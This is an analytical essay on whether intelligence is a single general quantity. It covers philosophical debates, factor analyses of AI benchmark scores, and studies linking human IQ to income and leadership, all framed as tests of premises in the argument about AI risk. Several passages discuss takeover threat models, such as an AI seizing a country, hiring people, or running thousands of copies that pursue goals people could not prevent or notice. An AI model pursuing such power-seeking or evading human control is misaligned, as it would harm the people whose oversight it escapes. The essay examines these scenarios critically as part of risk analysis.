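The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think it is a mistake to look for a single scale of intelligence, no matter how well abilities correlate in people. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they say that giving an AI system an overall score would require listing the types of task, deciding how much each type matters, testing the system on all of them and combining the results. One way of doing this might give the system a score of 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, would give a very different score.

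Treating intelligence as a weighted combination of abilities requires deciding which abilities to include, and this is difficult even before anyone chooses weights. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes a huge amount of processing, and AI researchers have spent decades on it. It isn't obvious that this ability should be grouped with solving verbal puzzles, but leaving it out would exclude a large part of what human brains do. Grasping an object with five fingers and responding to somebody's mood raise the same problem.

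Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in a pattern unlike any person's, and sometimes makes bizarre mistakes at things it is usually very good at. They draw two practical conclusions, one unwelcome to sceptics and the other to enthusiasts.

Researchers can make an image-recognition network misidentify a photograph by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Critics such as the psychologist Gary Marcus took this as evidence that the networks have only a superficial grasp of what they see. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the networks were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody infers from them that humans lack general intelligence. A network that confuses a strawberry with a toy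 poodle has a blind spot, but that mistake alone doesn't show how able the network is at anything else.

Enthusiasts make the opposite error when they infer broad ability from an IQ score. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, skill at these tests may go with other abilities, but the same need not be true of language models.

Both conclusions seem right but limited. A silly error is still evidence about the task on which it occurred, and a system that regularly makes such errors will struggle with any plan that depends on that task.

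Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably stay better than machines at some things as long as brains and AI systems work differently. This may well be true and still not be reassuring. Chimpanzees are still better than humans at some mental tasks, as Alexander admits, but that advantage has not given them much influence over their future.

### What the argument about risk needs

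Bostrom sometimes writes as if there were a single scale. In passages that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he imagines a machine matching an average human and later the combined intellect of humanity. They also point out that a graph of exponentially growing intelligence needs a quantity on its vertical axis. This should be something measurable, such as the time a machine takes to design a better chip.

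Most of the argument does not depend on the graph. Bostrom's own definition compares machines with people domain by domain. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams describes the prevailing view among people worried about AI in similar terms, as a prediction that systems will be far better than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. Observers could check that prediction one task at a time.

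Even this is probably more than the argument requires. A machine that could take control of a country would be dangerous even if it wrote bad poetry. But taking control would require several abilities, and one serious weakness could ruin the plan. A system that was brilliant at breaking into computers would achieve little if it lost track of its aims every few hours.

An AI system could, however, pay a person to do what it did badly, or work with other AI systems that had different strengths. Yudkowsky makes the related point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that it hardly matters to people on the outside whether they face one agent or a hundred, provided the whole behaves as if it were pursuing a goal. The general ability could therefore belong to a group of specialists.

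Giving up the single scale makes premise 2 harder to support. If intelligence were one quantity, machines that overtook the best mathematicians would presumably soon overtake the best generals and diplomats. Without that assumption, each relevant ability needs its own evidence.

It also takes away a possible source of warning. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, observes that people who expect machines to become humanlike before they become superhuman could be caught off guard. A system could become dangerous while still failing at things any ordinary adult can do.

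### No free lunch

In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet went further than denying that intelligence has a single scale and argued that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that the "no free lunch" theorem proves this. The theorem states that no problem-solving method can beat random chance across all possible problems.

Coin flips illustrate the reason. Four flips can come out in sixteen ways. Two of these begin with three heads, one ending in a head and the other in a tail. A forecaster who treats all sixteen as equally likely therefore has no reason to expect one ending over the other, and the same is true for every other beginning. Any rule that does better than chance on some sequences does worse than chance on others. Chollet concluded that intelligence is always specialised, and that humans are good at being human in the same way that octopuses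 are good at being octopuses.

Yudkowsky replies that the real world does not contain all possible problems in equal numbers. If a coin has come up heads a thousand times in a row, it will probably do so again. A forecaster who gave equal weight to every possible sequence would still consider heads and tails equally likely, and would never learn anything.

He illustrates this with a rule that takes its name from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose an observer knows only that a coin has some fixed chance of landing heads, and regards every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is

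(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, this gives a probability of 1/2 for heads. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227, or about 67 per cent. The observer starts with no opinion about which way the coin is biased and gradually finds out.

Laplace's rule never does much worse than always saying 50 per cent. Over ten flips there are 1,024 possible sequences, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent gives each a probability of 1/1,024. Laplace's rule gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1/11, which is 93 times as high. It gives any particular sequence of five heads and five tails a probability of 1/2,772, a little over a third as high. The rule does worse than the 50 per cent forecaster on 912 of the sequences, but never by more than a factor of about 2.7. It does better on the other 112, which a heavily biased coin produces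 far more often than a fair one.

Yudkowsky ranks several forecasters by generality. One that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is perfect only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule will be almost as good on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and can learn any other bias too. But if the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule will learn only that about a third of the flips are heads, while a human will notice the pattern and predict nearly every flip. Yudkowsky ranks Solomonoff induction above any human. This ideal method considers every pattern a computer could generate and favours the simple ones, much as Legg and Hutter's measure favours simple environments, but no real computer could run it.

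Yudkowsky is clearly right about the theorem. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who studies the limits of computation, was "profoundly annoyed" by Chollet's essay and called the theorem trivial. The ranking is less persuasive as a model of real minds. These forecasters can be ranked because each can learn nearly everything that the one below it can predict, which isn't true of language models and self-driving cars.

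Chollet also asked whether a newborn human brain would learn to control the body of an octopus. Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing a head start from an inability to learn. For example, one forecaster might always give a 73 per cent chance of heads, while another uses Laplace's rule but starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. Both begin at 73 per cent. If the coin actually lands heads only 7 per cent of the time, then after a thousand flips the first forecast is still 73 per cent, while the second has dropped to 13 per cent and is still falling. Evolution plainly gave human brains a head start at being human, but that doesn't settle which forecaster they resemble. People can learn to fly aircraft, so they can't be entirely like the fixed one.

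### LeCun and Hassabis

The same argument recurred in December 2025 between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that human generality is an illusion. He gave chess as one example, saying people are terrible at it because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

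Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat. He used "general" to mean that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models both approximately meet this standard. He added that although people play chess imperfectly, they invented it, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering.

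Two months later, Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, answered Hassabis in a paper. They doubt that brains meet his standard and say that meeting it would prove little. They argue that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that people seem general to themselves because they can't see their blind spots.

This is a fair objection to Hassabis's theoretical standard, because nearly any laptop would meet it "given enough time and memory". His remark about the 747 is harder to answer. Comparing human abilities with all possible problems repeats the mistake in Chollet's essay, since people will never have a reason to solve more than a tiny fraction of those problems.

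Goldfeder and colleagues' argument from limited resources supports Cegłowski's suggestion of a compromise better than the example of depression does. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more tasks, each task gets less, so a specialist should beat a generalist of the same size. Learning one task can also interfere with learning another. In a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun notes that the AI models that work well for proteins are highly specialised.

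The trade-off is real when resources are fixed, but AI companies keep adding chips. Tasks also overlap, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge, and learning one can help with another. They note that some large models send each query to a specialised part of the network, and they count this as a success for specialisation. It may be one for engineers, but a person in conflict with such a system would still face something that was good at many things.

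A weaker argument is that language models' errors grow exponentially with the length of the output. Slides from a Harvard lecture by LeCun (2024) give the chance that n steps are all correct as (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the chance that each step goes wrong. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a system would complete 500 steps without a mistake less than 1 per cent of the time. But the formula matters only if a single mistake ruins everything. AI systems now complete day-long programming jobs because they can test their work and fix their mistakes.

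Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that Hassabis called the AI systems of the time "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, and that LeCun did not expect language models to ever reach it.

Yet in the same Harvard slides, LeCun states that machines will without question eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains. In their paper, Goldfeder and colleagues propose that researchers aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outdo people at anything they do and can also learn useful tasks that are beyond them. Someone who feared Bostrom's superintelligence would have no reason to fear this system less because its designers refused to call it general. LeCun's own reason for being unafraid, which he gave on the podcast, is that being intelligent does not make something want to dominate. He disputes premise 5 of the argument about risk, which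 concerns the machines' aims, far more than he disputes how able they could become.

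## What AI test scores show about a general factor

Researchers test whether machines have anything like the g factor by treating AI models as the test takers and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks for AI) as the tests. The answer matters for the argument about risk because nobody has measured most of the abilities that a dangerous machine would need. If models that are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, the measured abilities are evidence about the rest.

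### Extracting the factor

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale each column so that its variance (how widely the scores spread) is 1. Then they find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of columns that captures as much of the difference among models as possible.

Suppose there are ten tests and every pair correlates at 0.5. No test stands out, so the best weights are equal. The ten variances add up to 10, but the plain sum of the ten scores has a variance of 55, because each of the 45 pairs adds twice its correlation (10 + 45 × 2 × 0.5). The method requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1, since otherwise anyone could inflate the result by using bigger weights. Each weight is therefore 1/√10, which cuts the variance from 55 to 5.5. The first principal component carries 5.5 of the total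 10, or 55 per cent. For n tests that all correlate at r, its share is

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With ten unrelated tests the share would be only 10 per cent.

Factor analysis, a close relative of this method, separates what the tests have in common from what is specific to each. In the example, one factor explains half the variance of every test, so it accounts for 50 per cent of the total variance but 100 per cent of the shared variance. Percentages from studies that use different methods are therefore hard to compare. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often generate random tables of the same size and discard any factor no larger than those the random tables produce.

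### What the studies found

The early studies disagreed about the number of factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues compared 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They needed three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word), to explain 82 per cent of the variance. With so few models, even the three-factor solution fitted the data rather badly.

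In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and one general factor explained 66 per cent of the variance in scores. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually explains 40 to 50 per cent of the variance. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which makes their scores more reliable, and because none of the tests covered spatial ability.

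In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that the first principal component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance in 77 models' scores on eight benchmarks. Using this pattern and data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent (a system that carries out tasks in many steps) from its scores on simpler tests.

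The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreements partly to changes in the population of AI systems. Recent studies agree more closely. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

The most informative recent study is Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The leaderboard had 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks, though some entries were the same model at different settings. The first principal component accounted for 79 per cent of the variance, and no second factor was larger than chance would produce. Even the four benchmarks that imitate paid work or test the use of software tools over many steps did not form a separate factor.

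Zhu then hid each of those four benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of those eleven accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81 per cent. One number therefore captures most of what the benchmarks measure. The eleven always included the other three work benchmarks, which made the hidden scores easier to predict.

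### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. It gives a model more credit for doing well on hard benchmarks, and treats a benchmark as hard if capable models do badly on it.

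The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, a record and well above the earlier trend. A week later it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score.

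Epoch set the scale of its index by assigning 130 to one 2024 model and 150 to one 2025 model. A forum post, *General capability*, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. The size of each step depends on the statistical model behind the scale, so the index's points do not provide the unit that intelligence lacks.

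Two models with nearly the same index score can also be good at different things. Epoch AI's results page *Claude Opus 4.5* gives that model an index score of 152, one point more than OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. On chess puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14 per cent and GPT-5 Pro 48 per cent.

Some of these differences form a pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component explains about half the variance. The second is barely larger than chance would produce, and models that score high on it are good at agent tasks but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

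### Newer models are better at everything

Scores on AI benchmarks correlate nearly as strongly across subjects as within them. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. But Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Similarly, vocabulary and shoe size would correlate strongly in a school with pupils aged four to fourteen, because older children know more words and have bigger feet.

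Three studies from 2026 tried to remove this effect. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Zhu and Krakauer, 2026) subtracted the score that each model's release date would predict and analysed what was left. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) did the same with model size, using the usual measure, the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the neural network.

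| Study | What it removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of shared variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of all variance | 90% | 77% |
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation between tests | 0.64 | 0.48 |

After the adjustment, the general factor is smaller but still present, and Kearns's average correlation is about the same as the usual figure for people. How much the factor shrinks is uncertain, because Zhu's data are compatible with both a fall of 33 percentage points and a small rise.

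Krakauer believes the factor is now breaking up as developers specialise. The first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models released after reasoning models appeared. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend, and Zhu's much larger and later sample still has one dominant factor.

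Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores on five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer thinks this suggests specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But the component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a high one has to be offset by lower ones. That alone would make the average correlation about −1/4, whatever the models were like.

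Removing the effect of release date from the scores may be wrong for the argument about risk. People worried about AI want to know whether next year's models will be better than this year's at nearly everything, and the trend over time is the best evidence that they will be. The adjustment helps show whether one current model is generally better than another, which matters to someone choosing which to buy.

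### One cause or many

A general factor can arise without a general ability. *A Gaggle of Gs* (Tredoux, 2025) recounts how the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson spent years arguing this against Spearman. Thomson imagined a mind made of many small, independent abilities, with each test drawing on a random sample of them.

Suppose there are 1,000 such abilities and each test uses a random half of them. Any two tests will share about 250 of their 500 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. The first principal component of ten such tests would account for about 55 per cent of the variance, as in the earlier example, even though no single ability has much effect on any score.

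*G Factor Thoughts*, by jordantgh, summarises a simulation by the statistician Cosma Shalizi in which eleven tests drew on hundreds of independent abilities. Factor analysis still found one general factor, which accounted for about 30 per cent of the variance. Shalizi's textbook chapter *Factor Models* (2016) describes principal component analysis as pure algebra, which condenses a table of numbers but cannot show what produced them.

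Spearman thought Thomson's examples contrived, and a mind made of a thousand equal and independent parts is hard to believe in. But Thomson was right that correlations alone cannot show whether test scores have a single common cause. The choice between the two models matters little for predicting test scores, since in Thomson's model a person with more of the small abilities would still do better on most tests. It matters a lot, though, for predicting what happens when one ability improves. If there is a single cause, strengthening it improves everything, whereas in Thomson's model practice at one task helps only with tasks that use the same small abilities.

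Epoch AI draws a similar distinction for machines. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and do so because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI counts the weakness of Claude models at advanced mathematics as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and the gains apparently did not spread to mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is rather stronger evidence for the contingent world.

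*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, and this relationship was very stable. Most skills specific to one benchmark barely depended on size once the researchers had accounted for the general factor. Skill at following instructions depended on how developers had trained the model, and the training that improved it tended to go with worse results on a test of reasoning about stories. Greater size seems to improve many abilities together, while later training can improve one at the expense of another.

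The argument about risk requires only that something raise many abilities at once, so it doesn't depend on the deep world. Computing power, data and money could raise them together even if they worked through many separate causes. A company with ten times the budget can buy better training for coding, biology and negotiation in the same year. In the contingent world, however, somebody has to pay for each improvement. Progress would slow if investment did, and an ability that nobody wanted might not improve at all.

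### Good at theorems, bad at tax returns

AI systems have very uneven abilities despite the general factor. OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. The same model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an AI system can operate a computer.

GPT-6 Astra did much worse at paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which Anthropic published in November 2026, gives scores of about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in that comparison.

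Scores were even lower on tax work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark contains 50 professional tax assignments in which the agent has to go through clients' records and spot problems the clients may have missed. GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8 per cent of its attempts, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8 per cent. A pass requires meeting 95 per cent of the grading criteria, which is strict but reasonable because clients expect their tax returns to be right.

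Raw percentages from different tests are not comparable, because one test may be harder. The unevenness of AI abilities shows up in comparison with people. Very few mathematicians could solve most of the FrontierMath problems, but thousands of ordinary accountants prepare tax returns for a living.

Factor analysis cannot detect this kind of unevenness, because it compares models only with one another. Suppose three models score 90, 95 and 100 per cent in mathematics and 1, 2 and 3 per cent in tax work. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly and a single factor explains all the variation, even though every model is excellent at mathematics and very poor at tax work. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with Chilson and Schwitzgebel's "strange intelligence".

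But AI is improving fast in its weak areas. In October 2025, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5 per cent of the projects acceptably, and that figure rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. The gap between how well AI proves theorems and how well it does freelance work may not last much longer, so any reassurance it offers may be temporary.

### Abilities nobody has tested

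None of Zhu's twelve benchmarks measures persuasion or the ability to outmanoeuvre human opponents over months. The general factor gives some reason to expect that a model which improves at everything else will improve at these too, and that reason is stronger the more closely they resemble the existing tests. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. At that correlation, using one benchmark to predict another would reduce the typical error by about 27 per cent, compared with a forecast that ignored it. Most existing benchmarks also have answers that a computer or an expert can mark, which makes them easier to train for than persuasion or strategy.

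Even a perfect correlation would only rank the models against each other, whereas premise 2 compares them with people. It would support the prediction that next year's leading model will be more persuasive than this year's, but not that it will be more persuasive than a good barrister or an experienced politician. That depends on the level the model reaches, and the tax results show that a system can be brilliant at mathematics and still be far worse than an ordinary professional at tax work. A system could equally be better at persuasion already than its other scores suggest.

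If the general factor is contingent, commercial demand is another clue to which abilities AI systems will have. Companies will pay for AI that can sell, negotiate and plan, and those abilities would all help a system seize power, even though hardly anyone is deliberately training one to do that.

To find out how far abilities spread without specific training, Epoch AI suggests giving models an unusual test that was not in their training data and checking whether the results follow general capability. But outsiders do not know what the training data contained, so they cannot tell which tests are unusual for a model. Persuasion is easier to measure directly, by having AI systems and skilled people try to change the minds of similar listeners. A long struggle for power against determined opponents is much harder to stage, and estimates of how a machine would do in one still rest largely on its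 scores on other tasks.

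## Whether intelligence explains who holds power among humans

Premise 3 is that greater intelligence brings greater power over outcomes. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but there is plenty of evidence about people, because psychologists have measured the intelligence of millions of them and it is usually easy to find out who ended up rich or in charge.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who often interviews AI researchers, thinks that human careers count against the premise that intelligence brings power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), he sets aside the definition of intelligence as success at achieving goals, since it makes the premise circular, and considers something closer to skill with abstract concepts. He argues that the most powerful people in the world do not have the most of this skill, remarking that "the physicists are not running the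 world". He suspects that extreme power is less closely related to this skill than to height.

Patel thinks power comes mainly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to work together under somebody's direction. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives its president a great deal of authority. Patel blames the opposite intuition, that power comes mainly from intelligence, on games such as Go and Diplomacy (a board game of alliances and betrayals), which isolate and reward strategic reasoning.

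Patel accepts that AI could seek power, since whatever skills and drives Trump has could exist in a digital mind. But companies are making AI smarter by training it on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel doubts that skill at those tasks has much to do with power. On this view, the future will look more like automated firms outcompeting everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways than like a single AI outthinking everyone.

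### Ability, pay and wealth

For decades, textbooks described tests of cognitive ability as one of the best ways to choose employees. The usual estimate of the correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.51. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered that estimate to 0.31.

Most of the reduction comes from changing one statistical correction. Employers can rate only the people they hired, who may vary less in ability than the applicants did, and this makes the correlation between ability and ratings look weaker. Height looks unimportant among professional basketball players for the same reason. Earlier researchers had scaled their correlations up to compensate, but Sackett and colleagues argued that they had often done so too much, because many of the studies tested existing staff, whose ability varied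 almost as much as the applicants' did.

If cognitive test scores and job performance both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.31, the higher scorer in a random pair is the better worker about 60 per cent of the time. At a correlation of 0.51, the figure would be 67 per cent. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same prepared questions, now appear to predict job performance better than cognitive tests do, with a correlation of 0.42.

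Income and wealth are closer to power than job performance, which is usually measured by a supervisor's rating. In *Do you have to be smart to be rich?*, Zagorsky (2007) analysed 7,403 Americans whom a government survey had followed since their youth. IQ correlated at about 0.3 with income and 0.16 with wealth. Each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, but Zagorsky detected no relationship between IQ and wealth after accounting for differences such as schooling and inheritance.

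This fits Patel's argument quite well, since wealth can pay for other people's work, which makes it closer to power than a salary is. But adjusting for schooling may hide part of ability's effect. If clever people get rich by earning degrees, comparing people with the same degree leaves that route out.

### The people at the top

Sweden has unusually good evidence on leaders. For decades nearly every Swedish man took a cognitive test at about eighteen, before military service, and researchers can link the scores to official records of what the men did later.

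*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) uses cognitive ability scores for more than a million men. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 per cent, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. Roughly one man in six scores higher than that, and hardly any of them run a large company. When the researchers combined cognitive ability with height and a psychologist's rating of traits such as persistence and social skill, the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5 per cent.

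Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) found in *Who Becomes a Politician?* that Swedish local politicians and members of parliament scored higher on both cognitive ability and leadership than the people they represented. They also outscored their own siblings, which is hard to explain if privileged families simply pass on both good test results and good connections.

The most striking result for Patel's argument comes from *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023), in which Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol studied 59,000 Swedish men. Cognitive ability and pay were strongly related overall, but above about €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the people just below them.

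Intelligence can matter a lot for reaching the top even though, as Patel rightly says, the people there are not the cleverest. Suppose that power and ability both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.3, as IQ and income do in Zagorsky's data. The most powerful person in a million is then about 4.75 standard deviations above average in power, but their expected ability is only 0.3 × 4.75, or about 1.4, standard deviations above average. That is an IQ of about 121, and some 77,000 of the million would be cleverer. Yet in the same model, a person with an IQ of 130 is about twenty-one times as likely to reach that level of power as a person with an IQ of 100.

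Even if extra intelligence helps everyone who has it, we should expect the person at the top to have an unremarkable mind. Moderately clever people far outnumber brilliant ones, and with a correlation of 0.3 between intelligence and power, most of the differences in power come from factors other than intelligence.

This model does not fully explain the plateau among Swedish earners, because in the model average ability keeps rising with income. Keuschnigg and colleagues suggest that family background and early advantages that compound over a career decide who gets the very highest pay. But they measured people's ability at each income, which is different from measuring their income at each level of ability. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) examined the second relationship in large British and American surveys and found no threshold beyond which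 more ability stopped helping.

One reader who replied to Patel asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The question is a good one because a job may require a certain level of ability and still go to whichever of the many qualified people has the most charisma, ambition or appetite for risk. Another reader made an untestable bet that ten more IQ points would have made Trump worse at winning power, since televised politics rewards instinct over deliberation.

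Powerful people can also hire the intelligence they lack. For example, the people who run the world are not physicists, but they employ many of them. A correlation between individuals' test scores and their power does not include the intelligence of their advisers.

### Clever people and clever countries

Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who has argued that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, whereas a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well it does. The proposed reason is that a person's intelligence also benefits others. Smarter societies save and cooperate more, and they can organise projects as complicated as making semiconductors.

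The national IQ figures are too poor to support much of this argument. Many come from datasets that the psychologist Richard Lynn compiled. The first large one, which Lynn published with Tatu Vanhanen in 2002, had test results for only 81 of its 185 countries, and they estimated the rest from neighbouring countries. Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas (2010) reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa using explicit rules about which samples to include, and their average was more than ten points higher than Lynn and Vanhanen's. Sear (2022) reviewed the national IQ datasets as a whole and concluded that they were inaccurate, biased and not comparable between countries.

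Even with better data, it would still be unclear whether high test scores help make countries rich or result from their wealth. Schooling and good nutrition raise test scores, and rich countries can afford more of both.

Patel's other example, which doesn't rely on national averages, is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty and was buried in an unmarked pauper's grave. Trevithick's intelligence brought him very little power, but Britain had many people like him, and their inventions helped it build an empire.

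An AI system could be in the same position, inventing things that make its owners powerful. Whether it stayed in that position would depend partly on whether it had other goals, which premise 5 covers.

### From people to machines

All these correlations come from people, whose abilities fall within a narrow range, so the basketball problem applies again on a much larger scale. Suppose an outcome correlates with ability at 0.3 among people. In a population whose abilities varied ten times as widely, the correlation would be about 0.95, if each step up in ability kept helping by the same amount and everything else that affects the outcome varied as before.

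The dispute is over whether ability continues to help at the same rate beyond the human range. Nobody has data on this, so the Swedish studies cannot show whether a vastly more intelligent machine would be powerful or weak.

Human abilities are also divided among different people. A brilliant physicist may be hopeless at politics, and a president may have little idea what physics could do with the labour and money a government controls. A reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a hypothetical AI system with the physicist's understanding and the president's social instincts. It adds that thousands of nearly identical copies of the system could run at once and pursue the same goals, perhaps in ways that people could not prevent or even notice.

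This reply uses Patel's own argument against him. If groups win because they cooperate, then a system that can copy itself and share what it learns has some of a group's advantages from the start. Companies work hard to get employees to understand each other and want the same thing, and copies might need much less of that work.

Copies of an AI with different instructions may work against each other. Nearly identical copies will tend to share blind spots, so a thousand of them are less useful than a thousand different experts. Even if the copies agree, their agreement doesn't give them authority over anyone else. They run on computers that belong to someone, and in Patel's account, a president is powerful because other people cooperate.

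Patel's contrast between outthinking people and outcompeting them is also less sharp than it looks. One commenter points out that Amazon outcompetes other shops because, as an organisation, it thinks very hard about stock, land and supply chains. An automated firm that beat every human firm would presumably think a lot too. The contrast matters more for how people would notice, because a firm wins customers in public, year after year, while a secret plan may become visible only when it succeeds.

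AI may turn out to have an advantage in trust. Another commenter imagines an election in which one candidate can speak to every voter individually and the other can't. The first candidate might lose, but only if the second had some other very large advantage. Talking to everyone doesn't guarantee being believed, though, and the objection in a further reply is that reach can grow faster than anyone's ability to verify who authorised what.

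A less speculative difference between people and AI systems is that an AI system has a company ready to distribute it. A gifted person can stay poor and unknown, as Trevithick did. A company that improves its AI model already plans to sell it to businesses and governments, and can give all its customers the new version within days. One of the commenters concludes from this that intelligence and power may go together more closely in AI than in people. I expect this is true of influence, at least, because people will act on a model's advice more as the advice gets better. Whether that influence amounts to power depends on who can overrule the advice.

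### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want to replace the word "intelligence" with "capability" and "power". Capability is what a system can do. Power is the ability to modify one's environment, and they think power is what matters.

Narayanan and Kapoor support the change by comparing ancient and modern people. Human biology has barely changed since prehistoric times, yet modern humans can alter the planet's climate. Brains cannot explain the difference, so they attribute it to knowledge, tools and technology.

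Humans have become far more powerful without becoming any cleverer, so a species' power can't be inferred from its intelligence alone. But people needed intelligence to develop the tools that made them powerful, and even a constant level of intelligence can produce tools that accumulate over time. A cleverer species might have developed them faster.

Separating capability from power makes the argument about risk easier to examine, because it then has two steps. Growing capability might give AI systems more power, and powerful systems might then escape human control. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who fear superintelligence tend to think the first step can't be stopped, so they work on giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather block the first step. They accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think institutions can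 decide how much power AI systems get.

The Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025) quotes Narayanan making the same point on the podcast *Hard Fork*. He says power belongs partly to the AI system and partly to the environment in which people deploy it, which "is something that we control". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. For example, an AI that rewrote itself would still need somebody's permission to run a hospital.

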